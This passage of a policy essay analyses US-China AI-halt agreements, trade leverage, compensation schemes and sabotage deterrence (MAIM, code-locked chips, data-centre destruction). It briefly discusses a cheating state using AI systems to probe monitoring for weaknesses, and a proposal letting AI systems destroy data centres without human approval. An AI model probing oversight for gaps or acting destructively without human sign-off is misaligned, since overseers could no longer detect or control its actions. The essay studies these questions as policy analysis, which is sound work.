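One critic of the plan doubted that Beijing would see things this way. The United States may be eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. The critic was unsure whether the AI gap would grow, whether an eight-month lead would be decisive, and whether Chinese leaders would recognise the danger if it were. A member of the project conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but thought it would strengthen the United States' reason, because the party falling behind has more to gain from a deal.

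That works only if the two governments agree about who is falling behind. If China believes it is catching up while the United States believes it is pulling away, both may prefer to race. If both thought the race was even, each would accept a 33% share in the calculation above, so an equal split would easily satisfy them.

The critic also pointed out that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which AI methods to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic expects that either country would tend to reject any fixed procedure the other accepted, and that neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote. The project member replied that even this kind of bargaining would be better than today's situation, because research would be public. But a government might well hesitate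 to sign without knowing how a dispute could be decided against it.

### Trade restrictions as leverage

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Throttling could mean restricting trade in general, or only the chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute that China's AI industry needs. Either would make refusing worse for China.

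Suppose that chip restrictions cut the share China expects from a race from 50% to 25% and raised the share the United States expects from 80% to 90%. China would then accept as little as 17%, so it would sign the 80:20 freeze. But the United States would now want at least 60%, which makes an equal split even harder to agree. The restrictions therefore work best for securing a deal that keeps China second. If China would rather race on bad terms than accept such a deal, as Goldstein and Salib's argument suggests, the United States would also have to offer to let it close part of the gap.

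China would probably believe a threat to restrict chips, since the restrictions would help the United States in a race. For the same reason, it might doubt that Washington would lift them once China had signed. A threat of broader restrictions is harder to believe because they would also hurt the United States. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul 2026) estimates that a sharp or complete break with the Chinese economy would cost over $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. China can also retaliate. It has reduced its dependence on the American market and has withheld critical minerals and magnets, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

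The United States has also already used much of its leverage over chips, though it can still enforce its controls more strictly or offer to lift them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely. Half-enforced controls would be a weak threat, and China would gain less from having them lifted.

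Restrictions may also become less effective over time. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the October 2022 controls greatly accelerated China's drive for technological self-reliance.

Pressure on other states has a mixed record. American pressure persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing in the 1970s, but both relied on the United States for protection. Severe sanctions did not make North Korea give up its bomb. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Throttling could make Chinese leaders feel they had even less time to act.

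### Paying the follower to hold back

The leader could instead make signing more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses a formal model to study which offers would work. In the model, two states research toward a decisive breakthrough without knowing how far away it is, and accidents during the research harm both.

Regular cash payments fail in this model. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer fears the follower and stops paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. A single upfront payment also fails, because the follower could take the money and keep racing.

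The two states can both be willing to sign if the follower stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same, so the follower could still start racing again if the leader stopped sharing. In one example with high stakes, the bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the follower would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather not share.

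The follower in this bargain permanently accepts second place, which Goldstein and Salib say China would not do. The bargain also would not suit an agreement to halt AI, because the leader keeps working toward the breakthrough. If both states had stopped, the leader would make no new discoveries, and each existing one it shared would narrow its lead.

Most other forms of compensation could also help the follower break out. The percentages below assume that China starts with 1.8 million H100-equivalents and that quadrupling compute halves its breakout time.

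| Payment | How it could speed up a breakout | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The follower can use them for research and save their answers for distillation | Access, but not the saved answers |
| Shared revenue | $10 billion would buy about 320,000 H100s at 2025 prices | Only future payments |
| Data centres in the follower's territory | Seizing 1 million H100-equivalents would shorten breakout time by 20% | Only if it can lock the chips remotely |
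| Relaxed export controls | Buying 3 million H200s would shorten breakout time by 39% | Only future sales |

Chips are the most contentious of these incentives. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (Jenkins, 2026) likewise argues that relaxing controls gives a competitor the tools to catch up. In May 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless cleared Nvidia to sell H200s to ten large Chinese technology companies (AlterNet, *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, 2026), and the United States got no limits on Chinese AI in return.

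The same sale might be an acceptable risk as part of an agreement. If China's breakout time were 24 months, 3 million H200s would shorten it to about 15. A leader that needed four months to detect and respond would still have 11 months to spare. Offering chipmaking tools would be riskier, because China could keep adding to its stock of chips after the agreement had collapsed.

The leader could reduce the risk by offering older models, or supervised computing time in a third country. But the follower would worry about losing these overnight, much as Iran lost its sanctions relief after 2018, so the offers that are safest for the leader are the least dependable for the follower. China also wants to rely less on American technology, which makes such offers less attractive to it.

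### States far from the frontier

A state that is years behind would give up little by joining, since it has almost no chance of winning a race. But it would be safer if the leading states stopped, whether or not it joined, so it may prefer to stay out and avoid inspections.

MIRI proposes to change that with rewards and penalties. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. States that stayed out could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. If an outsider moved toward superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

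The danger from a state outside the agreement would depend mostly on how many chips it had. Suppose a leader with 12 million H100-equivalents could break out in 6 months, and quadrupling compute halves the time. With equally good models and methods, a state with 20,000 H100-equivalents would need about 12 years, but a state with 1.25 million, roughly one year of the chip deliveries planned for the United Arab Emirates, would need only about 19 months. The coalition could therefore tolerate many small states outside the agreement, but it would need to bring in those that host large data centres.

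States outside the agreement could still pose a risk even with few chips. Companies might move forbidden research to them, and MIRI warns that even a few experienced researchers could greatly help a small programme. Its proposal would therefore forbid citizens and companies of member states from funding, teaching or assisting such research anywhere in the world. Better methods could also make up for a lack of chips, though MIRI thinks this would take a state with little compute many years.

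A member that leaves could be more dangerous than a state that never joined, because members would hold most of the world's AI chips. Under MIRI's proposal, a departing state would have 12 months to help put its large clusters out of use. A state leaving to race would have little reason to comply, so the other members would have to be able to stop it by force.

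## Can the threat of sabotage make up for unequal breakout times?

A state that can't develop AI as fast as its rival could threaten to disable the rival's project instead. This could protect it even if its own breakout time were decades long. But it would still have to notice a breakout in time and be willing to attack a nuclear power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed this kind of deterrence under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because either could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence on its own would have to expect other states to sabotage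 the project before it succeeded.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explained that MAIM relies on stopping a dangerous project early, much as the United States has tried to do in Iran, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. States would start with mild sabotage and escalate only if the rival carried on. They would also tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and avoid fortifying their own data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hoped this would work for some years, until states could verify each other's restraint more reliably.

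MAIM can work only if the slower state detects the faster state's project in time, the project is vulnerable, and an attack on it would not start an uncontrolled war.

### What sabotage does to the margins

In the two-state example at the start, B was exposed because A could break out in 2 months and B needed 36. If B could disable A's project within a month, B would not have to build the same system itself, so its own breakout time would no longer matter.

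| B's response | B's detection time | B's margin if A needs 2 months | B's margin if A needs 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the same system | 3 months | −37 months | −33 months |
| Disable A's project | 3 months | −2 months | +2 months |
| Disable A's project | 2 weeks | +0.5 months | +4.5 months |

Sabotage can therefore replace the ability to race, but B still needs inspectors or spies who find violations quickly. If breakout takes two months, B would have to detect the violation within a month.

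Sabotage also avoids a problem in Gan's game, where a state that thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe has no good reason to restart its own programme. It would still have a strong reason to stop its rival's programme.

However, sabotage may not punish cheating enough to deter it. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that giving up an AI project voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. In Gan's game, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a state and a successful breakout is worth 3.2. If a failed breakout returned the cheater to 2.5, the cheater would lose nothing by trying. Sabotage deters only if the cheater ends up worse off than if it had complied, for example because it also loses chips used for permitted work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined cheater would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and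 that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures.

### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviews the arguments on both sides. Delaney treats the United States as the leader and divides the case for MAIM into three claims, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

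| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing, or continue in protected sites |

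Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows American AI by six months or more. The estimates are Delaney's personal judgements.

A threat can deter without being certain. In Gan's game, a 32% chance of timely detection was enough to deter a breakout. If China expected to lose its power, Delaney's estimates imply a 36% chance that it would attack and that the United States would then give way. By Gan's standard, that would deter an American breakout only if China had at least an 88% chance of detecting it. This comparison is rough, because a military confrontation could harm the United States much more than the race in Gan's game, in which case a smaller chance would be enough.

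China has good reason to fear escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The attacks on Iran are weak evidence about this, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a war.

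### What would count as a violation?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and each one may seem too small to justify a war. A leading state could exploit this by gradually enlarging its data centres and training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states act when a rival has large numbers of AI systems doing AI research without human help.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is too late, because permitted work, such as AI systems writing software by themselves, is already very close to a decisive advantage. A model that is good at programming is probably also good at AI research, and it may gain further abilities after its training ends. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years. In the example above, B needed four months to detect and respond, so B would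 be safe if that step took a year but not if it took three months.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. This shows that a vague threat can deter a large and obvious attack, but it is weaker evidence that one can deter an AI project that advances gradually and looks like ordinary business.

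The slower state would also have trouble understanding what its rival was doing. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might misjudge what they saw. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

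Better security in the leader's laboratories would make the problem worse. It would protect the leader's advantage by reducing diffusion, but it would also keep the follower from seeing the leader's progress and block the mildest forms of sabotage, leaving mainly the more dangerous ones. Delaney therefore suggests that a government that wants MAIM to work should not aim for the highest level of security, although this would mean the leader accepting more theft so that its rival could feel safe.

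An agreement would partly solve both problems. MIRI recommends acting on earlier and more visible signs, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. If the parties had to declare all their large sites, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever its models could do, and inspectors would already be looking for it. Sabotage is therefore more promising as a way to enforce limits on chips than as a substitute for those limits.

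### How much time would an attack gain?

Destroying some of a rival's chips may gain little time. Suppose A needs six months to break out, and B attacks after four, when A has two months of work left. If quadrupling compute doubles research speed, destroying half of A's chips would delay it by less than a month. Destroying 90% would add a little over four months, and destroying 99% would add 18 months.

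A could also replace its losses. If the United States has seven times as many H100-equivalents as the 1.8 million inside China, it has about 12.6 million. Nvidia's suppliers could replace 90% of these in about six months at their 2026 rate, if they sent all their output to the United States and the country had somewhere to put the chips. B would then have to attack again, or use the time it had gained to negotiate.

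MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Losing the same share of its chips would slow a project's AI research by about 6%. In two tabletop exercises simulating an AI race, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but a MIRI researcher had not yet seen this halt development.

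The leader might also continue training in underground data centres or spread the training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat for a state to bury easily. Protecting them would take time and money that the leader would otherwise spend on AI. Consolidating chips under an agreement would make sabotage easier, because both parties would know where the chips were.

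Losses of equal size would hurt the follower much more. If the United States and China each destroyed 1.6 million of the other's H100-equivalents, American research would slow by 7% and Chinese research by two-thirds. The American advantage in compute would rise from 7:1 to 55:1. The United States also has bases and allies near China, while China has far less conventional military power within reach of the American mainland. So China, which most needs the threat of sabotage, would find it harder to carry out and would suffer more from retaliation in kind.

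### Plan A's version

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would give each country the ability to disable the other's AI as part of the agreement. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the extra compute could not speed up a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explained this reasoning in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026.

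Under the plan, new American chips would need a code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If one country stopped sending codes, the other's chips would stop. The countries would also build their new data centres abroad, where the rival could easily reach them, in case someone found a way around the codes. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the rival moved to seize a site, Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips rather than let it have them.

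Both methods would reduce the American advantage in military reach, because China wouldn't need to attack American territory, for example by firing missiles at data centres near Washington. Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp". It should still be extremely expensive, so that neither government would use it in a quarrel over tariffs.

The host countries might object. Friedman complains that the plan treats sovereign states as merely convenient places to put data centres. Kokotajlo thinks some government would agree in return for money, part-ownership of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. A host would also have a good deal of power over both countries, because it could seize or destroy the data centres itself.

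### Could they act quickly enough?

Forethought doubts that the parties could detect a violation or destroy the cheater's compute quickly enough, or that they would be willing to destroy it at all.

A breakout under Plan A could be so fast that detecting it within a few days might be too late. The cheater might finish before its rival acted, or it might copy its models and methods elsewhere and gain a head start in the race to rebuild. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought proposes that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work. Kokotajlo is more optimistic, because under Plan A the activity of research data centres would be published continuously. Rival companies and governments could examine the records at once, instead of waiting for an inspector's monthly visit. But this would not help if the cheater had falsified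 the records.

A cheater could also delay the destruction by disabling the code system in advance or sending troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its data centres.

### Would they be willing?

Forethought's main worry is that governments would be unwilling to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps governments from attacking. Under Plan A, that fear would discourage them from punishing a cheater, because a government that destroyed the cheater's data centres would expect to lose its own. The enforcing government would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. Forethought thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls that would have cost it far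 less.

The destruction would also put China further behind, because only the reserves would survive. The American advantage in compute would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1, and the advantage in research speed from 1.3 times to 3.2 times.

To estimate how much this could weaken China's threat, suppose each country expects a share of control over advanced AI equal to its share of the two countries' compute. If the United States cheats, China can expect 36% by racing, but only 9% if it destroys the data centres first. Destruction is then worthwhile for China only if it makes avoiding a catastrophe at least four times as likely. If a slower race after the destruction had a 60% chance of ending safely, China would destroy the data centres only if it thought the fast race had less than a 15% chance of ending safely. The United States would have an easier choice if China cheated, because destruction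 would raise its share from 64% to 91%.

The calculation leaves out the economic damage and the cheater's head start. The damage would make both governments more reluctant to act, but a head start would make China more willing. If China could expect only 15% from racing against an American project that was already ahead, it would destroy the data centres if it thought the fast race had less than a 36% chance of ending safely.

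Kokotajlo accepts that a government might not carry out its threat. In his example, a new American president believes that researchers have made superintelligence safe, and other countries are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck their economies. The United States goes ahead, and the others hope for the best. Kokotajlo still prefers this to an immediate race, because the world would have had several more years to study the dangers. He argues that governments would act if they were frightened enough, so the scheme depends on their judging the danger correctly. He says this is the project's greatest worry.

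Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible and faster to carry out, but a software error could destroy much of both countries' economies.

### When a third party can break out

The arrangement becomes harder to maintain if a third party catches up. In Forethought's example, Europe puts some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither country could destroy them all alone. If each could reach half, destroying that half would only slow Europe's research to 71% of its former speed. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest, but China and Europe could secretly cooperate on a breakout that the United States couldn't stop. Letting every party reach every site would avoid this, but would also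 let more governments start the destruction.

A state with no advanced AI could be the most willing to use force. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete by building its own. Russia would also have fewer data centres to lose if the United States retaliated. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might prefer a preventive war if it gave up hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A bargain between the United States and China would do little to reassure such a state unless it could see that neither was breaking out.

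### Do vulnerable data centres invite a first strike?

Friedman argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt states to attack first, seize them or destroy them after a false alarm. Nuclear powers reduce this danger by keeping part of their forces where an enemy can't destroy them, such as on submarines.

Plan A would preserve some of this protection. Even if A destroyed B's data centres, B could still withhold the codes for A's chips or send troops to A's sites. A would gain by striking first only if it could protect its own sites and bypass the codes. Such preparations could frighten B into acting first, so inspectors would need to check the code system as carefully as the data centres. Under MAIM without such an arrangement, an attacker would have a better chance of keeping its own chips, particularly if it had more of them or had hidden them better.

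A government whose nuclear forces can survive an attack also has time to check whether an alarm is real, because it can retaliate hours or days later. A government that suspects an AI breakout has to act before the breakout succeeds, so a short breakout time leaves it little chance to check. If two states each had a 1% chance a year of destroying a rival's compute by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be 18%, and with three such states it would be 26%.

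A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a huge advantage for the first state to finish would push rivals to launch unsafe systems before they were ready. A cheater that expected an attack on its data centres within days would have the same incentive to rush. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that a race between secret, fortified projects would cause even more panic.

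A false alarm could do less damage if the rival withheld codes than if it used troops or missiles. If the chips started working again once the rival resumed sending codes, a mistake might interrupt computing for only a few days. But a switch that did so little lasting damage would also be tempting to use in an ordinary dispute. Kokotajlo wants to prevent such use by making destruction so expensive.
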